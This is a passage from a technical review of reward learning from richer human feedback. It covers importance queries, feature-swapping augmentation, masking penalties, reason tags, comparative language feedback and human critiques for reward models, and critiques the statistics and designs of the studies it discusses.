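Basu and colleagues gave both methods 20 questions, but people were asked for two answers to each rich query. The rich-query learner could receive up to 40 answers from each person, compared with 20 for the comparison-only learner. Naming a feature also takes time, but the researchers don't report how much.

Suppose a comparison takes $t$ seconds and a rich query takes $k$ times as long. If the learner needs $n_c$ comparisons or $n_r$ rich queries to reach a given accuracy, rich queries save time when

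$$n_r\,k\,t < n_c\,t, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad k < \frac{n_c}{n_r}.$$

If a learner gains as much from 40 comparisons as from 20 rich queries, for example, the two methods break even at $k = 2$. To match the 20 rich queries in the user study fairly, the comparison-only learner should have had $20k$ questions. If a comparison takes 23 seconds and a reason takes 7, as assumed earlier, $k$ is 30/23, or about 1.3, which gives 26 questions. At $k = 2$ it would be 40. One could find $n_c/n_r$ from the learning curves in the simulations, but Basu and colleagues compare the methods only at equal numbers of questions.

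For a single question, we can estimate the break-even point by dividing the information from a rich query by the information from the choice alone. For the pair above that trades speed against clearance, with $\beta^f = 2.5$, this gives:

| $\beta^c$ | Choice alone | Choice and reason | Break-even $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 bits | 0.48 bits | 4.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.24 bits | 0.55 bits | 2.3 |
| 5.65 | 0.91 bits | 0.94 bits | 1.02 |

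If people compare as unreliably as they did in the comparison-only part of the pilot, a rich query is worth asking even when it takes twice as long as a comparison. If they compare as reliably as they did in the rich-query part, it is worth asking only if giving the reason adds no more than half a second to a 23-second comparison. These figures assume that $\beta^c$ is the same with and without the importance query. If the importance query itself raises $\beta^c$ from 1.6 to 5.65, the break-even ratio of query times is 0.94/0.24, or about 3.8, and rich queries would be worth asking for almost anyone.

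Measurements of $k$ from other tasks are encouraging but limited. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), crowd workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search and had to give a reason for each rating. Over 10,000 judgments, experienced workers took almost no longer when they gave a reason, which puts $k$ close to 1. But they were used to the task, unlike someone who has just bought a car. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people who answered a question about every feature took significantly longer than people who only made comparisons, while people who also described the important features in words did not. Each group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in time.

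## Asking about every feature, and what an unmentioned feature implies

Basu and colleagues asked people to name just one feature per pair. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Andi Peng, Yuying Sun, Tianmin Shu and David Abel asked people which option they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and, in a short description, which features had mattered. The learner treated features that people didn't mention as irrelevant. The title refers to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

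The options in these experiments are objects, such as mushrooms, and the learner only has to pick a good one from a set. The reward is again a weighted sum,

$$R(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{F} \theta_j\, g_j(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the object's value on feature $j$ and $g_j$ is a learned score for the values of that feature.

### One loss for comparisons, one for features

The learners described so far keep a belief over many possible weights. Peng and colleagues instead train a single reward function by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the answers people gave. If a person prefers object $A$ to object $B$, the loss for comparisons is

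$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a rationality coefficient of 1. The loss for feature preferences applies the same formula to one feature at a time. If $u_j$ is the value of feature $j$ that the person prefers and $v_j$ is the other object's value, then

$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{j=1}^{F} \log \frac{e^{g_j(u_j)}}{e^{g_j(u_j)} + e^{g_j(v_j)}}.$$

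The total is a mixture of the two,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{comp}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{feat}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best. At 0.5, every single answer counts equally. Since the feature loss adds up over all the features, six feature answers together count six times as much as the comparison they accompany.

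The feature loss contains the scores $g_j$ but not the weights $\theta_j$. The learner can use it to learn which values of a feature are better, but needs another source of information to learn the weights. Feature answers alone therefore can't distinguish Nora from Tom.

The feature answers could even mislead a simpler learner that has only one number per feature. Suppose two drives differ by one unit on speed and clearance, and the feature loss applies directly to the weights. The loss is 0.99 for Nora's weights and for Tom's, but only 0.95 for (0.5, 0.5). The feature answers would move the estimate towards equal weights, which are wrong for both Nora and Tom.

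### Swapping what the person didn't mention

The description is what can tell the learner about the weights. Peng and colleagues use it to create new training pairs:

1. The person prefers A to B and describes the features that mattered.
2. The learner marks every other feature as irrelevant to this choice.
3. It exchanges A's and B's values on one or more of the marked features and keeps the label "A is better".
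4. It repeats this for every combination of marked features and adds the results to the training data.

In the paper's example, a person prefers an object with feature values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2) and says the first feature mattered, perhaps because it measures poison. The learner swaps the two objects' values for the second feature and adds a new pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1).

If $k$ unmentioned features differ between the two objects, there are $2^k - 1$ ways to swap at least one of them. With five such features, a single answer yields 31 new pairs.

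These pairs can be the ones the learner was missing. Suppose drive A is one unit faster than drive B and keeps one unit more clearance, and Nora chooses A because of its speed. Swapping clearance produces a pair in which A is faster but keeps less clearance, which is the trade-off in overtaking. The copied label is also correct, since Nora prefers the new A by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A learner that began with Nora and Tom equally likely would raise its belief in Nora to 0.69, as if it had asked her to compare the new pair. Similarly, someone who prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because of its size" implicitly ranks a large blue box above a small red one.

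With only two features, the copied label is always right if the person correctly names the feature with the larger contribution. That feature decides the original choice, and it still decides the choice after the other feature switches which option it favors.

### Irrelevant here, or irrelevant in general?

The person may never care about an unmentioned feature, or it may just have made no difference to this choice. Peng and colleagues assume only that it made no difference for these particular values, so they swap the values that A and B already have. Assuming that the feature never matters would let the learner fill in any values. For five unmentioned features with three possible values each, that would give $9^5$ = 59,049 versions of a single pair, compared with 32 from swapping (including the original).

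The cautious assumption keeps the learner from drawing false conclusions about features on which the options agree. Suppose Tom sees two drives with the same clearance, chooses the faster one and truthfully says "speed". Swapping the clearance values changes nothing because they are equal. If the learner filled in arbitrary values instead, it could create a faster drive with one unit less clearance and label it as better, when Tom would prefer the slower one by 0.8.

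For features that do differ, however, the cautious assumption also affects what the learner infers about other choices. When the learner includes every combination of swaps, each unmentioned feature favours A in half the pairs and B in the other half, but the label is always A. The weight that best fits these pairs is zero. A linear reward has only one weight per feature, so evidence that a feature didn't matter in one choice becomes evidence that it matters little in all of them. The swaps also cancel any evidence about that feature from the original comparison. Other answers can move the weight away from zero again, but only if the person mentions the feature often enough.

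### When silence misleads

People may leave out a feature because it was less important than another, even though it did matter. Take someone with weights (3, 2, 2) who prefers an object with values (1, 1, 1) to one with values (0, 0, 0) and names only the first feature, which contributes most. The learner creates three new pairs:

| Features swapped | A | B | Score of A | Score of B | Is "A is better" true? |
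|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original pair) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Third | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Second and third | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 4 | No |

Neither of the unmentioned features outweighs the first one, but together they do. In general, the copied labels are all correct only if the named features' net contribution in A's favour is greater than the sum of the unmentioned features' absolute contributions. This condition is harder to meet as the list of features grows, because ten minor features can easily outweigh the one that a person names.

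By contrast, the answer model for importance queries takes "the first feature" to mean only that this feature probably contributed most. Suppose the learner considers the weights (3, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 0) equally likely and sees the answer above. The table shows its belief in the wrong weights, (3, 0, 0), with coefficients of 1 for comparisons and 2.5 for importance queries.

| What the learner uses | After one answer | After five identical answers |
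|---|---|---|
| The choice and the importance model | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| The choice and all three swapped pairs | 0.77 | 0.998 |

The person made no mistake in any of these answers. The learner becomes nearly certain of the wrong weights because it treats the swapped pairs as if the person had judged them.

How often people leave out a feature that matters depends on the question. Basu and colleagues asked which feature was "most responsible", so a correct answer leaves out any feature that mattered less. Swapping would be a poor way to use those answers. It is safer when people are asked to describe everything that mattered, but they may still stop after the one or two most obvious features. Hwang and colleagues, who train neural networks on reasons, similarly warn that a strict rule of this kind may "overly penalize legitimate differences".

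Swapping only one feature at a time could reduce the damage. If every feature favours the chosen object and the person names the one that contributes most, a single swap cannot reverse the preference. In the example, this keeps the two correct pairs and drops the false one. With five unmentioned features, it yields five new pairs instead of 31.

The learner could also ask people which features are irrelevant. Peng and colleagues decided against this because they considered the question redundant and the list of irrelevant features could be long. But the question is redundant only if people mention every feature that matters to them.

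Their feature questions already provide a partial check. The person with weights (3, 2, 2) would say that a value of 1 is better than 0 on the second feature, which is some evidence that the feature matters. This isn't conclusive, because the questions allow only two answers, and a person who doesn't care about a feature must still choose one. An "equal" option would make the check much more useful.

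### Simulated mushroom pickers

Peng and colleagues' main experiment used a mushroom-picking task. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The researchers created six rewards, with weights drawn from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. One feature matters in two of the rewards, three features matter in another two, and all six matter in the remaining two. Simulated users answered questions about random pairs without error, and their descriptions listed exactly the features that matter under the true reward.

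Peng and colleagues compared four versions:

- comparisons only
- comparisons and feature preferences
- comparisons and descriptions, with swapping
- all three types of answer

They measured the probability that the learned reward gives to the truly best mushroom, over five training runs. The version with all three types of answer learned an accurate reward from the fewest pairs, and comparisons alone did worst. Removing either feature preferences or descriptions made learning slightly worse, and both helped most when there were few pairs. They report learning curves with error bands but no significance tests.

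The advantage was larger when fewer features mattered, and the number of swapped pairs helps to explain why. If the three values of each feature are equally likely, two random mushrooms differ on a given feature two thirds of the time. The average number of new pairs per comparison is then:

| Features that matter | Features left unmentioned | Average number of new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.9 |
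| 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues write that descriptions helped with all three types of reward. This is puzzling given the last row, because when all six features matter, a complete description leaves nothing to swap. The improvement in that case may be chance, or some of the supposedly relevant features may have received a weight of zero, which was one of the possible values.

Feature preferences probably help most at the start because the learner soon runs out of new things to learn from them. Six features with three values each have only 18 pairs of values, three for each feature. Once the learner has heard which value is better in each pair, more error-free answers add nothing. A learner could therefore ask about each pair once, instead of about every feature in every comparison.

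The simulation can't show how well the inference from silence works, because the simulated users left out only features with zero weight. Every copied label was therefore correct, and even the stronger assumption that unmentioned features never matter would have been true. As in the driving experiments, the versions also had the same number of pairs but different numbers of answers. The simulated users gave one answer per pair with comparisons only, and seven with feature preferences.

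### Real descriptions of flights

The second experiment tested descriptions written by people. Jessy Lin and colleagues had shown people sets of three flights and a reward function, and asked them to describe the best flight. Peng and colleagues used 20 of these rewards with their descriptions, and turned each choice among three flights into two comparisons. The rewards cover eight features: price, number of stops, longest stop, how long before a meeting the flight arrives, and whether the airline is American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest. The language model GPT-4 read each description and marked every feature as relevant or not.

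The full method again learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the comparison-only version. This is encouraging, since leaving a feature unmentioned was probably a less reliable sign here that it didn't matter. Each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and if these were equally likely, a reward would depend on 6.4 of the eight features on average. But one description, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", mentions only two. Either people were leaving out features that mattered, or those features made no difference among the three flights they saw.

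But the result doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed. The full method also used feature preferences, which don't depend on what people leave out, and the researchers discuss its advantage only over plain comparisons. The descriptions could have helped a lot, or the feature preferences could have made up for false labels from swapping.

Swapping can also produce impossible flights. If A is an American flight, B is a Delta flight and the person mentions no airline, one of the swaps exchanges only the "American" feature, which leaves A with no airline and B with two. A linear reward can still score both, so this needn't hurt the learner, but it would matter for a model that has to process realistic objects. Peng and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to swap one feature of a text, such as toxicity, without changing anything else.

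They also acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without having any general preference about the size, colour or bounciness of balls. Their answers about each feature would then have little to do with the choice.

### Thirty-six people and what the questions cost them

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online to answer questions about mushrooms. They assigned 12 people to comparisons only, 12 to comparisons with feature preferences, and 12 to comparisons with feature preferences and descriptions. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of the six rewards from the simulation.

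As in the simulation, the full method learned the best rewards from these answers, especially when few features mattered. But the participants were applying the researchers' rewards, so the study doesn't show whether people can list the features behind their own preferences. Because the participants shared the same rewards, the learner could also combine their answers. Each group gave 60 answers per reward. A single user teaching a personal preference would have to give all 60 alone.

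The researchers compared each of the groups that answered feature questions with the comparison-only group on time and on three ratings:

| Measure | Feature preferences | Feature preferences and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | t = −1.86, p = .03 | t = −0.24, p = .41 |
| "Describing my preferences was relatively easy" | t = 2.31, p = .02 | t = 0.16, p = .43 |
| "I was frustrated with providing labels" | t = −3.07, p = .01 | t = −0.87, p = .19 |
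| "I could accurately communicate the best mushroom" | t = −1.81, p = .08 | t = 0.29, p = .77 |

People who were asked about every feature took longer, found it harder to describe their preferences, and were more frustrated. The signs of the differences suggest that the researchers subtracted each group's average from that of the comparison-only group. If so, people asked about every feature also felt somewhat better able to communicate their preferences, though this difference wasn't significant. None of the differences was significant for the group that added descriptions.

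The paper's statistics contain an error. It describes independent t-tests but reports 11 degrees of freedom for all of them. An independent test on two groups of 12 has 22, while 11 would fit a test on 12 matched pairs, which this study didn't have. The error may only be in the reporting, because a p-value of .08 for t = −1.81 fits a two-sided test with 22 degrees of freedom, not 11. The tests for time, ease and frustration were one-sided. A two-sided test for time would give a p-value of about .06, so the evidence that feature questions take longer is weaker than it looks.

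If descriptions slowed people down by half a standard deviation, a test on groups of 12 would miss the effect about two times in three. The reported t-value implies that the description group was about 0.1 standard deviations slower than the comparison-only group, but the 95% interval extends to about 0.9, which includes the 0.76 estimated for people who answered feature questions without descriptions. An early workshop version of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* described participants as "equally able" to communicate their preferences. The published version more accurately says there was "no significant difference".

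It would also be strange if writing descriptions made the task quicker, because according to the paper, the people who wrote them answered the same questions as the feature-preference group and then did something extra. The apparent saving could be a chance difference between two small groups, which the researchers didn't compare directly. Or people who wrote descriptions may only have had to compare the features they had named, which is how Hwang and colleagues summarise the method. That would have saved time by cutting the feature questions from six per pair to an average of 3.3.

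### Separate judgements for a robot arm

A more recent experiment more fairly compares asking several questions about each pair with asking about more pairs. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people watched two videos of a robot and judged them separately on several aspects, such as speed, smoothness and damage. For some tasks, people could name the aspects themselves. They could also mark the videos as equivalent on an aspect, but the learner discards those answers rather than using them as evidence that the aspect is unimportant.

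In one simulated task, the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order without dropping them. Torne and colleagues trained it on five judgements for each of 70 pairs, and compared this with asking only which video was better overall:

| Training data | Number of answers | Success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Five judgements on each of 70 pairs | 350 | 0.84 ± 0.09 |
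| One overall judgement on each of 350 pairs | 350 | 0.79 ± 0.06 |
| One overall judgement on each of 70 pairs | 70 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |

With only three training runs per method, these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. Still, five answers about one pair seem to have been about as useful as five answers about five pairs, and people had to watch far fewer videos to give them. The advantage was clearer in a task where the robot had to place a nut on a peg quickly, and in four tasks on a real robot, where the success rate averaged 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's.

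Torne and colleagues report that people gave each separate judgement roughly 1.85 times as fast as an overall one. Someone who gives five separate judgements about a pair would therefore need 5 / 1.85, or about 2.7, times as long for that pair. Asking about all five aspects saves time overall if it reduces the number of pairs required by more than a factor of 2.7.

The method also leaves a person to weigh the aspects against each other, because it doesn't combine them into one reward. The robot learns to produce behaviour with a requested score on each aspect, and the person then requests high scores. If speed and smoothness conflict, the person has to decide how much of each to request.

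## Reasons given in words, and features missing from the list

When Nora says "speed", a learner with a linear reward can raise its estimate of the weight on speed. A neural network has no single weight for speed, because it computes the reward from all its inputs together. A learner also can't assign a probability to each possible answer when a passenger types free text, such as "that felt rushed", instead of choosing from a list.

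Researchers have worked around this by training the network to predict the reason, training it to ignore anything the reason doesn't mention, and representing words and behaviours in a shared space where the learner can compare them.

### Predicting the reason as well as the choice

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people watched two clips of a simulated off-road robot heading for the same goal past the same obstacles. They picked the better clip and ticked the tag for every reason that applied, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

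The network that learns from these answers has one hidden layer and two outputs. One output is the reward at each moment, and the other is the probability of each tag for the preferred clip. Training minimises a joint loss,

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for the choices. $L_{\text{reason}}$ grows when the network gives a low probability to tags that people ticked or a high probability to tags they left blank. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a smoothness penalty on rewards that are very large or jump from one moment to the next, and it uses no human answers.

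The tags affect the reward only through the shared hidden layer. To predict "safe clearance", that layer has to represent the distance to obstacles. The reward output can then use that distance, but the loss doesn't require this. If Tom ticks "clearance" every time, the network could learn to predict the tag perfectly and still compute a reward that depends on speed. A tag is therefore weaker evidence here than in the answer model for importance queries, where naming a feature directly changes the belief about its weight.

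Nayak and colleagues collected answers on 350 pairs and used 90% of them for training. The robot learned to drive by maximising an ordinary task reward plus 0.2 times the learned human reward. It reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on the task reward alone. The second robot received no human feedback, so the difference could come from the choices, the tags or the smoothness penalty.

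Nayak and colleagues ran a separate ablation in which they removed parts of the loss, and this comes closer to isolating the effect of the tags. They tried two multipliers for the human reward. They also had three annotators choose between matched paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Loss used for the human reward | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Annotators' preference (0.1) | Annotators' preference (0.2) |
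|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Without the smoothness penalty, adding tags raised success by 6.6 and 3.3 percentage points. With the penalty, it raised success by 3.3 points in one case and lowered it by 8.4 in the other. Over the four comparisons, tags raised success by about 1 point on average, while the penalty raised it by almost 9. The annotators' choices followed a similar pattern, with tags helping a lot without the penalty and making no real difference with it.

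A likely explanation is that a network trained on 315 pairs fits some of the noise in them, and that predicting the tags limits this. The penalty has the same effect but requires no input from people. The results also vary a good deal between sets of runs. The full method's success rate is 73.3% in the ablation but 77.5% in the paper's main comparison, at the same multiplier.

### Finding the moment a reason refers to

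Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people type their reasons and used them for something that tags can't easily do, which is to identify the part of a behaviour that someone liked or disliked. Their task was a simulated robot crossing a room with three people in it. The method has four steps:

1. The person picks one of two videos and may type why.
2. GPT-4 matches the text to a fixed list of features (distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature mentioned, it records whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low.
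3. A program searches the chosen video for the stretch where that feature is highest or lowest.
4. Training raises the reward for stretches the person approved of and lowers it for the others, in addition to fitting the choices.

If someone writes "it kept away from the people", the program finds the stretch where the robot was farthest from anyone and trains the network to reward that stretch. The choice alone would show only that the whole video was better.

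Forty people recruited online judged 20 pairs each, half of them with a text box and half without. The robot trained on choices and text reached a reward of just over 0.8, and the robot trained on choices alone reached about 0.6. Each robot learned from 400 answers, but Holk and colleagues don't report how much longer people took when they also typed reasons.

People wrote a reason for only about half of the pairs, because they had no preference in about 14% of them and explained their preference 61% of the time when they had one. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader 86% of the time on which features a text mentioned and 77% of the time on whether the person approved. About 12% of the features it reported weren't in the text. Holk and colleagues consider this error more serious than overlooking a reason, which still leaves the learner with an ordinary comparison. GPT-4 misread speed most often,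 perhaps because the instructions described the robot's goal, which favours moving fast, while people near a robot often want it to slow down.

Holk and colleagues also tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, where it needed half as many questions as learning from choices alone. The test favored the method because the simulated user gave reasons about forward speed in a running task and distance to the target in a reaching task, which are close to the true reward in each.

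### Training the reward to ignore things

When a person gives a reason, it also implies that the features they didn't mention don't matter. Peng and colleagues used this to create new training pairs by swapping unmentioned features. A neural network can also learn to ignore these features through a penalty on the reward itself.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, developed such a penalty for learning from demonstrations. A robot arm carries a mug across a table, and the person shows it a path and gives an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". The network's input is a list of 19 numbers describing the positions and orientations of the gripper and nearby objects. GPT-4o reads the instruction and produces a mask, which marks every number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). The training loss then includes

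$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{j\,:\,m_j = 0} \big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $s$ is a situation from the demonstrations and $s^{(j)}$ is the same situation with random noise added to input $j$. If the reward changes when an irrelevant input changes, the loss goes up.

With a linear reward, for example, adding noise $\varepsilon$ to input $j$ changes the reward by $\theta_j\varepsilon$. *Masked IRL* draws the noise uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average penalty is $|\theta_j|/2$. This penalty pushes the weights of inputs marked irrelevant towards zero, but a weight can stay nonzero if it helps fit the data enough. The network can therefore recover from a wrong mask, which would be impossible if those inputs were deleted.

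In simulation, this difference appeared when the masks contained errors. With perfect masks, deleting inputs and penalising them both beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, while the penalty still worked. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the one trained with the penalty. In tests with demonstrations on a real arm, the penalty reduced regret relative to the network without a mask by 45% with GPT-4o's masks and by 59% with perfect ones.

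The person never answers a question about relevance in this method. GPT-4o infers it, and the quality of the inference depends on the wording:

| Instruction | Share of inputs marked relevant that really were | Share of relevant inputs that GPT-4o marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("stay away") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

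To clarify an instruction, the model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and looks for what the person was avoiding. It found the intended meaning 76% of the time. The errors in the last column do more harm than the others. Marking a relevant input as irrelevant trains the network to ignore something the person wants, while marking an irrelevant input as relevant only leaves the network as unconstrained as it was before.

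The masking loss needs only a reward model and a mask, so it should also work with comparisons. If a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because it's big enough", a mask that marks colour as irrelevant would penalise any reward that depends on colour. Asking people which features matter could supply the mask without relying on a language model's guess.

### "Slower near the person"

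A remark such as "go slower near the person" identifies a feature and the direction in which it should change. It can also refer to a single behaviour, so whoever gives the feedback needs to watch only one video.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a learner for such remarks at the University of Southern California. Before it meets a user, the learner trains on pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and another turns each sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training minimises

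$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is small when $\psi$ points in the direction that leads from A to B. The sentence "move faster" thus comes to stand for a direction in the space, whether or not anyone wants the robot to move faster.

When a user watches a trajectory $\phi$ and makes remark $l$, the learner constructs a hypothetical improved trajectory at $\phi + \psi_l$ and treats the remark as two kinds of comparison. The improved trajectory should be better than the original, and it should also be better than the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, because the user could have made those remarks but didn't. The second kind resembles an importance query because it assumes that people mention whatever would help most. In simulations, using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

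The second assumption has the same problem with ranges. Suppose Tom watches a drive that keeps as much clearance as the road allows but is ten units slower than it could be. More speed would gain him 0.1 × 10 = 1 and more clearance isn't possible, so he says "faster". All the imagined improvements have about the same length, so a learner with a linear reward would conclude that a step towards speed is worth more to Tom than a step towards clearance, when the opposite is true. Hirota and colleagues account for the distance from the best trajectory when they select the next video, but not in the loss that trains the reward.

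In their user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 typed remarks and answered 20 comparisons, and half of them started with the remarks and the rest with the comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the best trajectory under the robot's current estimate of the reward.

- Ratings over the whole session were higher with remarks, and the difference was statistically significant.
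- In a survey afterwards, scores for the method that used remarks were 23.9% higher on average.
- People took 11.3% less time per question with remarks, even though they had to type, probably because they watched one video instead of two.
- Eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and six found remarks convenient.

This is a better result than most in this field, because people were expressing their own opinions and giving the extra information took them no more time. However, the sample was small, and both methods used random videos, so well-chosen comparisons might have narrowed the gap. A further study of ten people used information gain to select the videos for remarks. Ratings were somewhat higher than with random videos, but the difference wasn't significant.

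The learner also can't reliably interpret remarks about features that its training didn't cover. Hirota and colleagues generated the training sentences from three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and its success with the spoon. A remark about noise, which isn't one of them, would have no reliable direction in the space.

### Written reasons for language-model preferences

People who compare a language model's responses can also write down why one is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these written reasons to train generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one.

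Developers usually train these models by rewarding a correct pick. But with only two options, a model can pick correctly for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues compared the models' critiques with critiques people wrote for the same pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique didn't match the person's 26% of the time. For a smaller model trained only on picks, the figure was 44%. Some of these critiques were false, and others complained about trivial faults while missing the main one. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because two people may have different good reasons for the same preference.

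To train on reasons as well as picks, the researchers gave a model this reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the pick is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if the pick is right but the critique does not match,} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the pick is right and the critique matches.} \end{cases}$$

Another language model extracts the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap. The reward also includes a penalty for badly formatted answers. Only one of the datasets contained human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained an additional model to predict the reward for pairs without a critique. When they left this model out, rewarding overlap on some pairs and only the choice between answers on the rest worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether.

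With the rest of the training unchanged, critiques raised accuracy on all seven test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. The average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the average with critiques as 64.8%, which doesn't match its own results for the seven sets. The benefit was clearer when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train another language model. Four language models judged the responses, preferring the version trained with critiques 52% of the time and the other version 39% of the time, with the rest ties.

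Human critiques are expensive, so some researchers have language models write them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses a collection of texts that professional writers had edited without explaining their edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations, guided by a few examples from experts, and the reward models were given them only during training. Such explanations may help a reward model learn what good writing looks like, but they can't reveal why a particular writer made an edit, because the model that wrote them had only the same texts and judgements as the learner.

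*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts. Models that wrote out their reasoning agreed with people 81.8% of the time, while ordinary reward models agreed 52.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. But the two groups were different models with different training, so we can't attribute the gap to the reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' controlled comparison, human reasons improved accuracy by about two points.

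### When the true reason isn't on the list

Importance queries, tags and GPT-4's readings of typed reasons all rely on a list of features that someone wrote in advance. If the list omits what a person cares about, that person may be unable to answer truthfully.

Ruth is a passenger who cares mainly about smoothness. Her weights are 0.8 on smoothness, 0.1 on speed and 0.1 on clearance, but the car's list of features contains only speed, clearance and lane position. Drive A avoids stop-and-go traffic, so it is one unit smoother and one unit faster than drive B. Ruth picks A because it's smoother. When asked which feature was most responsible for her choice, she says "speed", because it is the only listed feature that differs between the drives.

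A learner that considers only Nora's weights and Tom's, and assumes $\beta^f = 2.5$, raises its probability for Nora's from 0.5 to 0.68 after one such answer and to 0.98 after five. Suppose the car can then overtake, gaining a unit of speed but losing a unit each of clearance and smoothness. The learner predicts a reward of about 0.8, but Ruth's true reward is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.8. Asking her more questions of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of Nora's weights, as long as the smooth drives are also the fast ones.

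The simplest fix is to add "something else" to the list. The answer model can assign it a probability by treating it as a feature with some typical contribution, such as 0.8. On this pair, Nora would say "something else" 39% of the time and Tom 69% of the time. If Ruth says it, the learner's probability that she has Nora's weights falls from 0.5 to 0.36. That is reasonable, because someone who cared a lot about speed would probably have named it. The learner should also give less weight to Ruth's choice of A, since that choice seems to have been decided by a feature the learner can't see.

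"Something else" means something different from "I don't know". Basu and colleagues let people skip the feature question, but they model a skip as meaning that no listed feature stands out. Ruth knows exactly why she chose A. Treating her "something else" as a skip would lose the most useful thing she could tell the car, that its list is incomplete.

### Teaching or learning the missing feature

The car still has to find out what the missing feature is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the person teach the feature directly. The person guides a robot arm from a position where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent, for example from just above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a score that falls along the path. A path with 20 recorded positions gives 190 pairs in which the earlier position should score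 higher, so a few paths provide a lot of training data. The person teaches only the feature, and the robot still has to learn its weight. The method suits features that depend on position better than a feature like smoothness, which depends on how the motion changes over time.

A learner can also try to learn a missing feature from ordinary comparisons. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written driving features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, computed by a small neural network from the car's lateral position, speed, heading and distance to the other car. They trained the network and the weights of all five features together to predict a person's choices.

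Fifteen drivers each answered 100 comparisons for training and validation and another 75 for testing. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features predicted best. In general, predictions improved most for drivers whose choices the original features predicted poorly, so a poor fit may be a sign that a feature is missing. A second learned feature was redundant.

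The person doesn't have to do anything new, but one drawback of the method is that it can find only what its inputs and training pairs contain. The four inputs describe a single moment, so the network can't directly measure how sharply the car brakes, which is the feature Ruth would want. Also, each drive that Katz and colleagues showed during training was the best one for some weighting of the four original features, so other aspects of the driving varied only as a side effect.

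The other drawback is that the learned feature has no name. Katz and colleagues could interpret it only by plotting how it responded to one input at a time. For one driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, which overlaps with a feature already on the list. A car can't ask a passenger whether "feature five" was the reason for her choice, so a reward learned this way may predict her choices better but give her fewer ways to explain them.

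### Editing the list in words

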